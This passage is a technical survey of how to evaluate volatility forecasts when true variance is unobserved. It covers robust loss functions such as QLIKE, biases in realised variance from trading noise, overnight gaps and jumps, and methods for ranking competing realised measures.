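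A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average simple loss against the threshold θ. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast is at least as good under every valid loss. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) calls this forecast dominance. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) recommends the diagram because checking the thresholds is easier than checking every loss function. Using a proxy causes no new difficulty because the difference between two simple losses is also linear in the proxy.

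For a true variance of 1, the forecast of 0.5 has a positive loss only at thresholds from 0.5 to 1, and the forecast of 1.6 only at thresholds from 1 to 1.6. Neither dominates the other, which is why squared error and QLIKE could rank them differently. A forecast of 1.3 would dominate 1.6, because its error is smaller and in the same direction.

Dominance is rare, according to *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019). *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which applies the method to measures of financial risk, says one advantage is that nobody has to choose a loss function beforehand, but acknowledges that an inconclusive diagram is little help to someone who has to pick a forecast.

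Another option is to choose the valid loss with the best statistical properties. In Patton and Sheppard's simulations, QLIKE was generally best at telling forecasts apart. The Diebold–Mariano test with squared error and squared returns requires daily returns to have more than eight finite moments, which is a demanding condition for assets with frequent extreme moves. Losses with b above zero require even more. With b = 2, a test at the 5 per cent level rejected true null hypotheses only 2 to 3 per cent of the time.

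QLIKE's weakness is at the low end of the scale. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* describes it as robust to extreme observations in the right tail but less robust in the left. A forecast of 0.05 when the variance is 1 gives a loss of 16, more than fifty times the loss from a forecast of 0.5. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* sets a minimum for both the forecast and the outcome before computing QLIKE. These properties help an evaluator find a real difference in a small sample, but they don't help decide which ranking is right when the two losses would disagree even in an infinite sample.

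Reschenhofer and colleagues propose losses outside the admissible class. They suggest likelihoods based on a t-distribution for daily data and an F-distribution for intraday data, and squared error on log realised variances where those are close to normal. They accept likelihoods that are not exactly robust to a noisy proxy in order to reduce sensitivity to outliers. The resulting bias depends on the assumed distribution. If returns are in fact normal, the ordinary likelihood of a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom favours a forecast 1.22 times the true variance. The log transformation causes almost no bias in the simple setting of the table above, but it favours a forecast 0.41 times the true variance in the two-component model. The objection shows that admissible losses do not settle every ranking, but not that other losses rank variance forecasts better.

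The most direct approach is to judge a forecast by its intended use. Patton and Sheppard discuss an investor who wants the portfolio with the lowest variance. The true variances and covariances give the lowest possible portfolio variance, so comparing portfolio variances cannot rank a wrong forecast above the correct one, but it can rank them equally. If two uncorrelated assets have variances of 1 and 4, the best portfolio puts 80 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second, for a variance of 0.8. Forecasts of 10 and 40 lead to the same portfolio, although they are ten times too high. Most other financial uses require further assumptions, such as an option pricing model, and the ranking then depends on those as well.

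### Targets that are averages

A target allows a proxy if and only if it is the expected value of some quantity. The variance qualifies because it is the mean of the squared return, and so does the covariance of two assets, which is the mean of the product of their returns. The intraday proxy for the covariance is the realised covariance, the sum of the products of the two assets' intraday returns.

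Laurent, Rombouts and Violante (2009), in *Consistent ranking of multivariate volatility*, extended Hansen and Lunde's condition to whole matrices of variances and covariances. QLIKE also has a matrix version,

tr(H⁻¹S) − log|H⁻¹S| − K

where H is the forecast matrix, S the proxy, K the number of assets, and tr the sum of the diagonal elements. With one asset it reduces to the ordinary QLIKE. Absolute error fails here too, as *Multivariate GARCH and portfolio variance prediction* notes. A correlation does not qualify on its own, because it is a ratio, and dividing one unbiased estimate by another generally gives a biased result.

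Holzmann and Klar extend the argument to higher moments. The third moment of tomorrow's return, E[r³ | F_t], indicates whether large falls or large rises are more likely, and the fourth, E[r⁴ | F_t], reflects how common extreme moves are. Each is the mean of a power of the return, so the daily return raised to that power is an unbiased proxy. It is also an extremely noisy one, and intraday returns can provide better ones:

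realised third moment = Σ r_i³

corrected fourth moment = Σ r_i⁴ + 6 Σ_{i<j} r_i² r_j²

The correction is needed because the sum of fourth powers alone is far too small. For m normal returns with a total variance of σ², that sum averages 3σ⁴/m, whereas the fourth moment of the daily return is 3σ⁴. The products of squared returns make up the difference.

On the day with returns of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.2 per cent, the daily return and all its powers are zero. The realised third moment is −0.12, because the cube of the 0.6 fall outweighs the cubes of the rises. The fourth powers add up to 0.23, and the correction raises this to 1.98, which equals the average fourth power of the daily return over the 32 possible sets of signs.

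Both formulas leave out terms that average zero in Holzmann and Klar's simulations, where the intraday shocks are independent. These terms need not average zero for real stock indices. If a fall in the morning makes the afternoon more volatile, the product of the morning return and the squared afternoon return is negative on average, and the realised third moment leaves it out. A proxy that works in the simulations may therefore be biased for an actual index.

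The simulations reused GARCH and ARCH volatility forecasts, converting each into a forecast of the higher moment using the known distribution of the shocks. They therefore test the proxies and do not show that changes in the distribution's shape are predictable.

| Target | Set-up | Result with the intraday proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Third moment | 6,000 days, 13 skewed, fat-tailed returns a day | Better separation of the correct model from the others, but far fewer significant differences than for variance |
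| Third moment | 1,500 days, otherwise the same | No difference significant even at the 10 per cent level |
| Fourth moment | 1,500 days, 13 normal returns a day | Nearly the same pattern as for variance, with slightly smaller statistics |
| Fourth moment, modelled directly | 1,500 days, 100 normal returns a day | Every difference significant with QLIKE; none with squared error and the daily return |

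Fat-tailed shocks greatly reduced the power of the fourth-moment comparisons. Since actual returns have fat tails, an evaluator will probably need long samples for either moment.

Ratios of two means also qualify if the evaluator has an unbiased proxy for each. Skewness and kurtosis, the standardised third and fourth moments, do not qualify in this way because they divide by a power of the variance, but an evaluator can still compare forecasts of them jointly with forecasts of the second moment. Holzmann and Klar's result is compatible with the claim that only means qualify, because they use a proxy for a power of the outcome, whose mean is the target, whereas Hoga and Dimitriadis use a proxy for the outcome itself.

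### Value-at-Risk

Banks often need a quantile instead of a mean. Value-at-Risk at the 1 per cent level is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred, which makes it a quantile of the return distribution. Evaluators usually score such forecasts with a loss based on

(1{r ≤ x} − α)(x − r)

where x is the forecast quantile, α is its level, here 0.01, and the first term, 1{r ≤ x}, is 1 if the return is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. The loss difference between two forecasts bends as the return passes from one forecast to the other, so it is not linear in the return, and a correct mean does not protect it.

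Noise in the measured return is enough to make a quantile loss favour the wrong forecast. Suppose the true return is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so its 1 per cent quantile is −2.33. If recorded closing prices add independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the recorded return still has the right mean, but its 1 per cent quantile is −2.60. The loss would then favour a forecast of −2.60 over the correct −2.33.

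Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that no useful condition can replace unbiasedness for quantiles if the loss difference must be right for every pair of forecasts, because the proxy would need exactly the same distribution as the outcome. For a particular pair, the two distributions need only agree over the range between the forecasts. When comparing forecasts of −2.2 and −2.6, for example, errors that affect only large gains do no harm. A very poor forecast widens the range and makes the condition harder to meet.

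Realised variance cannot replace the daily return in scoring a Value-at-Risk forecast, however precisely it measures the day's variation, because it has no sign and carries too little information about the shape of the return distribution. An evaluator could multiply its square root by −2.33 to get a 1% quantile, but that would assume a normal distribution. For a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, the multiplier is −2.61. Forecasters may therefore use intraday data freely to produce the forecast, but evaluators must score it against the daily return.

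Forecasts of the entire distribution have the same problem. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that, under a common score for such forecasts, replacing the outcome with a proxy generally changes the expected loss differences, even when the forecasts compared are the true distributions of the outcome and of the proxy. Holzmann and Klar add that if a proxy has the correct quantile given F_t, a perfect quantile forecast still ranks first, but two imperfect forecasts may be ranked in the wrong order. Whether the result extends to expectiles, which are related to quantiles but based on squared errors, is an open question.

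### Economic growth

The distinction between means and other targets also applies outside finance. For example, nobody observes the true growth rate of gross domestic product. Tax returns reach statisticians late, and some US figures rest on a business census held only every five years. The first three estimates for the first quarter of 2008 showed the US economy growing, but the latest show a fall of almost 2.5 per cent.

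Mean growth is a valid target if the errors in the growth estimates are unpredictable when the forecasters issue their forecasts. Hoga and Dimitriadis did not have the true figures, so they instead tested whether the differences between six measures of growth were predictable. Of 75 tests, two rejected unpredictability at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. These tests would miss an error common to all six measures, although Hoga and Dimitriadis consider such an error unlikely because the measures come from different approaches.

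Their comparison of growth forecasts made one, two and four quarters ahead used squared error, and none of the p-values was below 5 per cent. For private forecasters' predictions one and two quarters ahead, the estimated loss difference in favour of the shorter horizon was between 0.46 and 0.56 with all six measures. For Federal Reserve staff predictions two and four quarters ahead, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.41. The theorem makes loss differences equal in expectation, but they can still vary across measures in a sample of 140 quarters or fewer.

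## When the realised measure is biased

A tangent loss ranks forecasts correctly only if the proxy's expected value given F_t equals the target. Realised variance can fail this condition because trading frictions distort recorded prices, the market closes overnight, or prices jump. How much harm a given bias does depends on which forecasts the evaluator compares.

### The midpoint rule

Let the proxy's expected value be σ² + b, where b is the bias. For two forecasts x and w, with x the lower, the expected difference in squared error is

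E[(x − y)² − (w − y)² | F_t] = (x − w) · (x + w − 2(σ² + b))

The first factor is negative, so the lower forecast has the smaller expected squared error when the proxy's mean, σ² + b, is below the midpoint of the two forecasts, (x + w)/2. A bias therefore reverses the ranking only if it moves the proxy's mean past that midpoint. Forecasts of 1 and 2, for example, have a midpoint of 1.5. If the true variance is 1.2, a bias of 0.2 shrinks the gap in expected squared error from 0.6 to 0.2 but doesn't change the ranking, and a bias of 0.3 produces the tie found earlier.

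A rival can beat an exactly correct forecast only if the rival's error is in the direction of the bias and smaller than 2b. A biased proxy therefore still reveals large errors. Under QLIKE, the tipping point is xw · log(w/x)/(w − x). For forecasts of 1 and 2 this is 1.39, compared with 1.5 under squared error, so a smaller upward bias is enough to reverse the ranking.

In Li and Patton's formulation, replacing the target with a proxy changes each day's squared-error difference by twice the proxy's error times the gap between the forecasts, w − x. A constant bias b therefore shifts the average difference by 2b times the gap between the forecasts' average levels, and it does not affect the ranking if those levels are equal. Two HAR models fitted to the same measure come close to this case, whereas a HAR model and a GARCH model fitted to daily returns may have quite different average levels.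 A bias that grows in turbulent markets can affect the ranking even when the average levels are equal, because it favours whichever forecast is higher on those days.

### One measure in both roles

If the true variance is 1.0 but the realised measure averages 1.2, a forecaster who fits a regression to the measure will forecast 1.2, because the regression reproduces the average of its target. A rival correctly forecasts 1.0.

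With an unbiased proxy, the correct forecast of 1.0 has a lower expected squared error than the forecast of 1.2, by 0.04. The ranking reverses, by the same margin, when the proxy is the biased measure, whose mean is 1.2. Expected squared error favours the forecast closer to the proxy's mean, so the higher forecast ranks first whenever that mean is above 1.1, the midpoint between the two forecasts. QLIKE also reverses the ranking with this biased measure.

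The more precise a biased measure is, the stronger the apparent evidence for the wrong forecast. If the measure has a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected t-statistic in favour of the wrong forecast reaches 2 after 16 independent days. The squared daily return would favour the right forecast, but with normal returns its expected t-statistic would take about 800 days to reach 2.

The harm comes from using the biased measure to evaluate forecasts. If the evaluator used an unbiased proxy, a biased forecast would score worse, and the forecaster could correct it by comparing past forecasts with past squared returns. In the realised GARCH models that Chang used, the measurement equation makes this correction during estimation. Such a model could correctly forecast 1.0 from the biased measure and still score worse than a HAR model that forecasts 1.2, if the same measure were used to evaluate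 both.

### Trading frictions

Hansen and Lunde (2004), in *Realized Variance and Market Microstructure Noise*, give the arithmetic for the simplest kind of noise. Each recorded log price equals the underlying log price plus an error with mean zero and variance ω², independent of the price and of every other error. Since the error enters each return at both ends of the interval, it adds 2ω² to the return's expected square. Over m intervals,

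E[RV] = IV + 2mω²

Halving the interval halves the true variance within it but leaves the 2ω² unchanged, so the total bias doubles.

Hansen and Lunde estimated an average integrated variance of 5.797 and a noise variance of 0.0042 for the aluminium company Alcoa, using trades from 2000 to 2002. With these values, their formulas give the following errors, as percentages of integrated variance, for a trading day of six and a half hours.

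| Interval | Returns per day | Bias | Random error (standard deviation) | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 minutes | 78 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 1 minute | 390 | 57 | 12 | 58 |
| 5 seconds | 4,680 | 681 | 19 | 681 |

The overall error is smallest at 77 returns a day, or almost exactly one every five minutes, the customary interval. For Microsoft, a more heavily traded stock, it is smallest at 148, or about one every two and a half minutes.

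An evaluator has reason to sample less often than these figures suggest. Random error cancels out of the expected loss difference and averages away over many days, but bias does not, so the case for sparser sampling grows stronger as the evaluation covers more days. With Alcoa's bias of 11 per cent at five minutes, a forecast up to 23 per cent too high would beat the correct one. At thirty minutes, that limit falls to about 4 per cent.

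Actual noise is less orderly than this model assumes. When Hansen and Lunde estimated ω² from price quotes for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index, every estimate was negative, which is impossible for a variance. They also found that average realised variance fell as sampling became very fine, whereas independent noise would make it rise. They infer that the noise moves against the underlying price. Quotes that adjust slowly could have this effect. If the price rises by 0.10 per cent at once but the quotes rise by 0.06 in one interval and 0.04 in the next, the squared returns add up to 0.0052 instead of 0.0100.

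The sign of the bias is therefore uncertain at very short intervals. Andersen, Cebiroglu and Hautsch (2017), in *Volatility, Information Feedback and Market Microstructure Noise*, show that the sign depends on how strongly prices correct their errors, relative to the signal-to-noise ratio. The bias can also change within a sample because, as Li and Patton note, intraday prices have become more plentiful and less noisy over two decades.

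### Hours without trading

A stock's close-to-close return includes the overnight price change, but realised variance from the trading session leaves it out and is therefore too low for judging forecasts of close-to-close variance. If variance averages 0.8 during the session and 0.2 overnight, a HAR model fitted to session data forecasts about 0.8 and a correct GARCH model of close-to-close returns forecasts 1.0. Scoring both against session realised variance would favour the HAR model, even though its forecast omits the overnight variance.

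Hansen and Lunde (2005), in *A Realized Variance for the Whole Day Based on Intermittent High-Frequency Data*, study three ways to account for the overnight period. The first scales realised variance by the ratio of the average squared close-to-close return to average realised variance, which is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 here. The second adds the squared overnight return to realised variance. The third takes a weighted sum of realised variance and the squared overnight return, with weights chosen to minimise the error.

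Rescaling makes the measure right on average, but it may not meet the stricter condition given F_t. If a company is due to report its results after the close of day t, its overnight variance might be 1.0 instead of 0.2. The true close-to-close variance is then 1.8, but the rescaled measure still averages 1.0, and anyone who knew the report date could have predicted the shortfall. Adding the squared overnight return instead of rescaling avoids this problem if overnight and daytime returns are uncorrelated, but it makes the proxy noisier. With normal returns and five-minute data, the variance of this proxy is about 0.096 on an ordinary day, compared with 0.026 for the rescaled measure and 2 for the squared daily return.

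An evaluator may estimate the scaling factor from the whole evaluation sample if it is used only to score forecasts. A forecaster who uses the same factor to build a forecast must estimate it from data up to the close of day t. An evaluator can also avoid the problem by asking every forecaster to forecast the open-to-close variance.

### Jumps

Whether jumps bias realised variance depends on the target. If the target is the conditional variance of the return, jumps cause no bias, because that variance also includes the risk of jumps. If the target is integrated variance, realised variance is too high by the sum of the squared jumps.

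In one of the simulations Li and Patton use to test their theory, jumps arrive on average once every 20 days and their squared size averages 2.0, so they add 0.1 to the expected quadratic variation of every day. Average integrated variance in that model is about 0.55, so realised variance overestimates it by about 18 per cent on average, although it has no such bias on days without a jump.

Jump-robust measures remove much of this. Bipower variation replaces each squared return with the product of neighbouring absolute returns:

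BV = (π/2) · (m/(m − 1)) · (|r₁||r₂| + |r₂||r₃| + … + |r_{m−1}||r_m|)

The factor π/2 in bipower variation makes its average correct for normal returns. A jump affects one return, and multiplying that return by an ordinary neighbour keeps the jump's contribution small. On the day with an integrated variance of 0.80 and a jump of 0.5 per cent, the jump adds 0.25 to realised variance. With five-minute returns it still adds about 0.11 to bipower variation, so exact unbiasedness is implausible for this measure.

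Liu, Patton and Sheppard (2013), in *Does Anything Beat 5-Minute RV?*, describe an alternative that leaves out every return above a threshold. They set the threshold at four times the typical size of an intraday return, estimated from the previous day's bipower variation. If that day was similar, the threshold would be about 0.4 per cent and the jump would usually drop out. Neither measure suits an evaluator whose target is the conditional variance, because removing jumps would make the proxy too low.

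### Using every price without the noise

Sampling every five to thirty minutes reduces the bias from noise but discards most of the recorded prices. *High frequency market microstructure noise estimates and liquidity measures* (2009) argues that discarding data is generally bad statistics and describes the two-scale estimator as a way to avoid it.

The two-scale estimator averages the realised variances from several sparse grids, such as prices at 9:30, 9:35 and so on, then at 9:31, 9:36 and so on. Averaging lowers the random error but leaves the bias. The realised variance from all prices is mostly noise, so it can be used to estimate that bias. With Alcoa's noise and a true variance of 1, the five-minute grids average 1.113 and the five-second returns give 7.81. There are 60 times as many five-second returns, so their bias is 60 times as large. Subtracting a sixtieth of 7.81 from 1.113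 leaves 0.983. This also removes a sixtieth of the true variance, and dividing by 1 − 1/60 corrects for that and gives 1.

The error of this estimator shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6) for n prices, so halving it takes 64 times as many prices. Zhang (2004), in *Efficient Estimation of Stochastic Volatility Using Noisy Observations*, combines many time scales instead of two and reaches the best attainable rate, n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many prices.

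Realised kernels use the fact that noise makes neighbouring returns move in opposite directions. An error that raises one recorded price raises the return before it and lowers the return after it. In the simplest version, which Hansen and Lunde's 2004 paper analyses, the evaluator adds twice the sum of the products of neighbouring returns to realised variance, which exactly cancels the expected effect of independent noise. For Alcoa, this measure performed best at intervals of about 20 seconds, with a mean squared error 64.5 per cent below that of the best plain realised variance. Full realised kernels add products of returns further apart, with declining weights, so they also handle noise that lasts longer than one interval.

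The simple version can give a negative variance on a single day. For the returns of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.2 per cent, the products of neighbouring returns add up to −0.62, so the corrected measure is 0.90 − 1.24 = −0.34. Liu and colleagues include a kernel that is always positive and allows the noise to depend on the price.

Pre-averaging takes the average of several neighbouring prices before computing returns, which cancels much of their independent error. A correction removes the remaining error, but it requires an estimate of the noise, and that estimate contains some of the true variance. *Dependent Microstructure Noise and Integrated Volatility Estimation from High-Frequency Data* (2017) first estimates integrated variance by pre-averaging, uses the result to correct the noise estimate, and then uses the corrected noise estimate to improve the variance estimate.

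### Several proxies with different faults

Every noise correction relies on assumptions about the noise that an evaluator can rarely verify. Scoring the same forecasts with several proxies is a useful check if their likely biases differ. Thirty-minute realised variance has little noise bias, a realised kernel responds differently to frictions, and the squared close-to-close return includes the overnight move and needs no intraday prices. If all of them favour the same forecast, a fault in only one proxy cannot explain the ranking. Agreement between five-minute and four-minute realised variance is much weaker evidence, because they share nearly all their faults.

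Li and Patton apply this check to forecasts of the correlation between stock returns. Across a range of proxies, adding intraday information to the forecasting model improved its accuracy, but adding a term that let correlations rise more after prices fell together did not.

Comparing the average realised measure with the average squared return can also reveal a bias. With normal returns and a constant variance, the average squared return over 1,000 days has a standard error of about 4.5 per cent of the variance. A bias of 11 per cent would probably show up, but one of 2 per cent would not. The check is weaker when returns have fat tails.

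### When the error is small enough to ignore

Li and Patton's argument for ignoring a proxy's error requires that error to shrink faster than the sampling error of the average loss difference. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of days. Without noise, the proxy's error typically shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of intraday returns per day. The requirement is therefore met if n/m goes to zero.

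The condition describes a limit and gives no cut-off for a real sample. With 1,000 days, n/m is about 13 for five-minute returns and 0.2 for five-second returns. Noise makes the requirement much stricter because noise-robust measures converge more slowly. By the same reasoning, m must grow faster than n² for the multi-scale estimator and realised kernels, and faster than n³ for the two-scale estimator. With 1,000 days, n² is a million, and no trading day contains that many useful prices. However, these conditions are only sufficient. They treat the full size of the proxy's error as bias, so a proxy whose errors cancel on average can do well without meeting them.

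Li and Patton simulated samples of ordinary size. They tested, at the 5 per cent level, a true hypothesis about the difference between two forecasts' expected losses, so the rejection rate should be 5 per cent. The table gives the rejection rates, in per cent, with 1,000 days to estimate the models and 1,000 to compare them.

| Outcome used in the score | Variance, no jumps | Variance, with jumps | Correlation |
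|---|---|---|---|
| True target | 7 | 8 | 23 |
| Proxy from 5-second returns | 7 | 8 | 23 |
| Proxy from 1-minute returns | 7 | 7 | 23 |
| Proxy from 5-minute returns | 7 | 7 | 23 |
| Proxy from 30-minute returns | 6 | 3 | 23 |

Five-minute proxies gave nearly the same results as the true target. The only clear exception was the 30-minute proxy in the column with jumps. That proxy was bipower variation, and 13 returns a day were probably too few to remove the jumps. The high rates for correlation appear even with the true target, so they come from the test's standard error. Computing the standard error another way lowered these rates to 7 per cent with every proxy.

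The simulated prices contain no trading frictions, so the table does not support using five-second realised variance on recorded prices. The theory requires a proxy that approaches the target as sampling becomes finer. When prices are noisy, plain realised variance moves away from the target instead, and daytime data cannot recover overnight variance however finely they are sampled. Li and Patton add that they have no ready correction for cases where the proxy's error is too large to ignore.

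### Clipping on purpose

Some evaluators accept a bias in exchange for stability. Wang, An and Zhu (2021), in *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies*, point out that Patton's guarantee concerns expected losses, but a few extreme returns can dominate the average loss in an actual sample. Their proxies use daily returns and limit the influence of the largest ones.

The simplest proxy clips squared returns, replacing any value above a threshold with the threshold. With normal returns and a variance of 1, clipping at 4 lowers the proxy's mean to 0.92 and its variance from 2 to 1.23. Clipping at 9 lowers the mean only to 0.995. Wang and colleagues raise the threshold with the square root of the number of days, which keeps the bias at about the same order as the sampling error and means that almost no clipping occurs in long samples.

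Their preferred proxy also averages over time. It applies the Huber estimator to the squared returns of day t+1 and the following days, giving later days less weight. The estimator finds a centre by penalising small deviations by their squares and large ones in proportion to their size. The evaluation may use returns from after day t+1, but the average is a good proxy only if volatility changes slowly.

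Wang and colleagues tested the proxy on 691 days of Bitcoin returns from 2019 and 2020. They compared an ordinary weighted average of past squared returns with a Huber forecast built from the same past data. In the table, both forecasts weight past returns with a half-life of 14 days.

| Loss and proxy | Ordinary forecast | Huber forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (millionths), ordinary proxy | 4.115 | 3.162 |
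| Squared error (millionths), Huber proxy | 3.285 | 2.233 |
| QLIKE, ordinary proxy | 0.804 | 1.352 |
| QLIKE, Huber proxy | 0.584 | 0.831 |

Over the full sample, the choice of proxy did not change which forecast ranked first, although squared error and QLIKE gave different winners. Over moving windows of 180 days, the Huber proxy gave steadier rankings under squared error. That is weak evidence that the rankings are correct, because a biased proxy can consistently rank the wrong forecast first.

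The QLIKE rows may contain a milder form of the shared bias. Switching to the Huber proxy cuts the Huber forecast's disadvantage from 0.55 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues attribute a similar narrowing in the 180-day windows to the proxy's resistance to extreme volatility. But the gap would also be expected to narrow if the forecast and the proxy both understate variance after clipping large returns. In the same way, a forecast of 0.92 beats the correct forecast of 1.0 under the proxy that averages 0.92. Bitcoin's true variance is unknown, so these results can't separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a subjectively chosen clipping level could favour a forecast that uses a similar one.

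Their theory also excludes GARCH-type volatility, in which today's return affects tomorrow's variance. After a turbulent day, a GARCH model usually forecasts a fall in variance over the following weeks. A proxy that averages over those weeks would be too low for day t+1, and this error would be predictable at the close of day t.

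## Comparing realised measures for the same day

An evaluator who needs a proxy can choose among plain realised variance, realised kernels, pre-averaging and many other realised measures, each with its own settings. A natural criterion is how close each measure comes to the day's quadratic variation, θ_t. But if two measures of day t are ranked using a third measure of the same day as the proxy for θ_t, the ranking can be wrong even if all three are unbiased, because they are computed from the same prices and their errors are therefore correlated. Forecast evaluation differs because the forecast is made before the prices used to compute the proxy are observed.

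### Errors in common

Let a measure be A_t = θ_t + a_t and the proxy y_t = θ_t + v_t, where a_t and v_t are errors. The expected squared gap between them is

E[(A_t − y_t)²] = E[a_t²] + E[v_t²] − 2E[a_t v_t]

E[v_t²] is the same for every measure, so it cancels in a comparison. The last term does not cancel, because one measure may share more of the proxy's error than another. For a forecast, the corresponding term is zero because nobody can predict the proxy's error at the forecast origin.

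Suppose measures A and B are unbiased and have independent errors with variances of 0.10 and 0.05, so B is more accurate. If the evaluator uses A as the proxy, A's loss is 0 because A is compared with itself. B's loss is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so A appears more accurate.

Partial overlap can also reverse a ranking. On a day with a constant variance of 1, normally distributed returns and no trading frictions, realised variance has an error variance of 2/13, or 0.15, when computed from 13 returns and 2/78, or 0.03, when computed from 78. The same day's squared return is an unbiased proxy, but the expected squared gap between it and realised variance from m returns is 2 − 2/m, which is 1.85 for 13 returns and 1.97 for 78. The less accurate 13-return measure scores better because it shares more of the squared return's error, and its advantage exactly equals the difference between the two error variances.

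### Borrowing the next day's prices

*Data-based ranking of realised volatility estimators* (Patton, 2011) compares each measure of day t with a proxy from day t+1 to avoid errors shared by the measure and the proxy. The method needs no specific assumptions about microstructure noise and can compare measures that sample prices in different ways. Patton applied it to IBM prices from 1996 to 2007.

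In the example, suppose that quadratic variation changes from one day to the next by a random amount with variance 0.30, and that the next day's proxy has an error variance of 0.20. If the change and the proxy error are both unrelated to the errors of A and B, they add 0.50 to each loss.

| Compared with | Loss of A | Loss of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true quadratic variation | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
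| A itself | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| An unbiased proxy from the next day | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

The method identifies the 0.05 difference in accuracy between the two measures, but not the accuracy of either one. An evaluator sees only 0.60 and 0.55, and cannot tell how much of each comes from the measure, the proxy or the overnight change in volatility.

The measures of day t are fixed at the close of day t, so the theorem for forecasts applies to them. Comparing them with an unbiased proxy for day t+1 ranks them by how well they forecast volatility on day t+1, but the evaluator wants to know how well they measure it on day t. Patton connects the two by assuming that quadratic variation follows a random walk, so its expected value on day t+1 equals its value on day t.

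If volatility instead returns quickly towards its average, the method can rank the wrong measure first. Suppose quadratic variation averages 1 and is either 0.5 or 1.5 today, and tomorrow's expected value is half as far from 1, at 0.75 or 1.25. A measure that reports 0.75 on low days and 1.25 on high days is wrong by 0.25 every day, yet the next-day comparison would rank it above a perfect measure. The problem nearly disappears when volatility reverts slowly. If 95 per cent of today's deviation carries over, tomorrow's expected value after 1.5 is 1.475, which is closer to the perfect measure's 1.5 than to the other's 1.25.

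Actual volatility is closer to the slow case. Liu and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for measurement error, the correlation between quadratic variation on consecutive days averages 0.95 across 31 assets. Mean reversion also does little harm when a measure's errors are unrelated to the level of volatility, because such errors add the same amount to the loss whatever the next day's volatility is. The assumption is weakest for price jumps. A jump raises today's quadratic variation but may not affect tomorrow's, so a measure that ignored jumps could rank best even if it measured today's quadratic variation badly.

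The next-day method also needs many days. With normal errors, the expected t-statistic for the difference between A and B would reach 2 after 40 days if quadratic variation were observable, and after 520 days with the next-day proxy. With the next day's squared return, which has an error variance of about 2 when the variance is 1, it would take about 2,250 days, or nine years of trading.

### Almost 400 measures against one

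The largest application of the method is by Liu and colleagues. Their 2013 discussion paper covers 398 measures, and the published 2015 version covers over 400 and reaches the same overall conclusion. The discussion paper uses prices from January 2000 to December 2010 for ten US and UK stocks, five stock indices, and futures on indices, currencies and government bonds. The measures include plain realised variance, kernels, two-scale and multi-scale estimators, and measures based on the high and low prices within short blocks. Sampling intervals run from one second to 15 minutes, and some measures use trades while others use the midpoint between bid and ask quotes.

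Liu and colleagues used five-minute realised variance from trade prices as the benchmark, QLIKE as the loss and the next day's squared open-to-close return as the main proxy. With hundreds of other measures tested, some would beat the benchmark by luck, so they used a procedure by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf that limits the chance of even one false finding.

No measure was significantly better than the benchmark for any asset, while an average of 185 were significantly worse. With four more precise proxies, including 15-minute realised variance and a realised kernel, almost two-thirds of the measures were significantly worse. Only one asset, the futures contract on the ten-year US Treasury note, had any significantly better measures, and the number ranged from 9 to 28 depending on the proxy. Using a realised kernel as the proxy did not favour other kernels, which suggests that the one-day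 gap removes the shared errors.

Liu and colleagues are partly reassured that the test has enough power because it rejected many measures as worse. This reassurance is limited, because some of those measures, such as plain realised variance from one-second prices, were bad by design and so easy to reject. A slight improvement on five-minute realised variance is much harder to detect.

Their other results suggest that some measures are more accurate than five-minute realised variance, which was not among the ten best by average rank in any of the five asset classes. They also computed a model confidence set for each asset, a group of measures that should contain the best one with 90 per cent probability and is chosen without using any measure as a benchmark. The sets contained between 3 and 143 measures, averaging 40. They included 30 per cent of the one-minute realised variances, 29 per cent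 of the one-second realised kernels and 18 per cent of the five-minute realised variances.

One-minute realised variance and a multi-scale estimator became less accurate relative to the benchmark when bid-ask spreads widened, mainly for individual stocks and index futures. The preferred sampling intervals were generally longer for thinly traded assets.

### The best predictor is a different measure

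Liu and colleagues also used each measure as the input to a HAR model and compared the forecasts, so the inputs came from earlier days than the volatility being forecast. They estimated each model on the previous 500 days and forecast up to 50 days ahead. They also added 206 jump-robust measures, which did not belong in a comparison of quadratic variation estimators.

Truncated realised variance, which drops unusually large returns, did best on average. For forecasts one to five days ahead, the confidence sets contained 63 per cent of its five-minute versions and 66 per cent of its 15-minute versions, compared with 38 and 41 per cent for plain realised variance.

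A measure that is less accurate for today can therefore be better for forecasting tomorrow. On the earlier day with an integrated variance of 0.80 and a quadratic variation of 1.05, a truncated measure that removed the jump would be about 0.80. That is 0.25 below the day's quadratic variation, but if the jump has no effect on later volatility, 0.80 is the more useful input for a forecast. Liu and colleagues tested each measure alone and only in the HAR model, so the best measure might differ in another model or when measures are combined.

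### A test without the random walk

Bowers and Heaton (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Competing High-Frequency Estimators of Quadratic Variation*, replace the random-walk assumption with assumptions about the measures' errors. If those errors are uncorrelated from day to day and unrelated to quadratic variation, the variance of the daily change in a measure is

Var(A_t − A_{t−1}) = Var(θ_t − θ_{t−1}) + 2 · Var(a_t)

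The first term on the right is the same for every measure, so half the difference between the variances of two measures' daily changes equals the difference between their error variances. In the example, the daily changes have variances of 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B, and half the difference is 0.05, which is the correct difference in error variance.

The condition is slightly weaker than the formula suggests, because the errors of the two measures may be related to quadratic variation as long as the relation is the same for both. Bowers and Heaton prove that it is the same when each measure equals the sum of all squared returns plus a weighted sum of products of different returns. Plain realised variance has this form at any frequency, because squaring a five-minute return gives the squares of its one-second returns plus their products. Realised kernels and multi-scale estimators also have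 it, while pre-averaging and the usual two-scale estimator have it approximately. Measures based on price ranges do not. The condition also fails when a jump-robust measure is compared with an ordinary one and prices jump, so the new test cannot be used to check how well truncated realised variance works.

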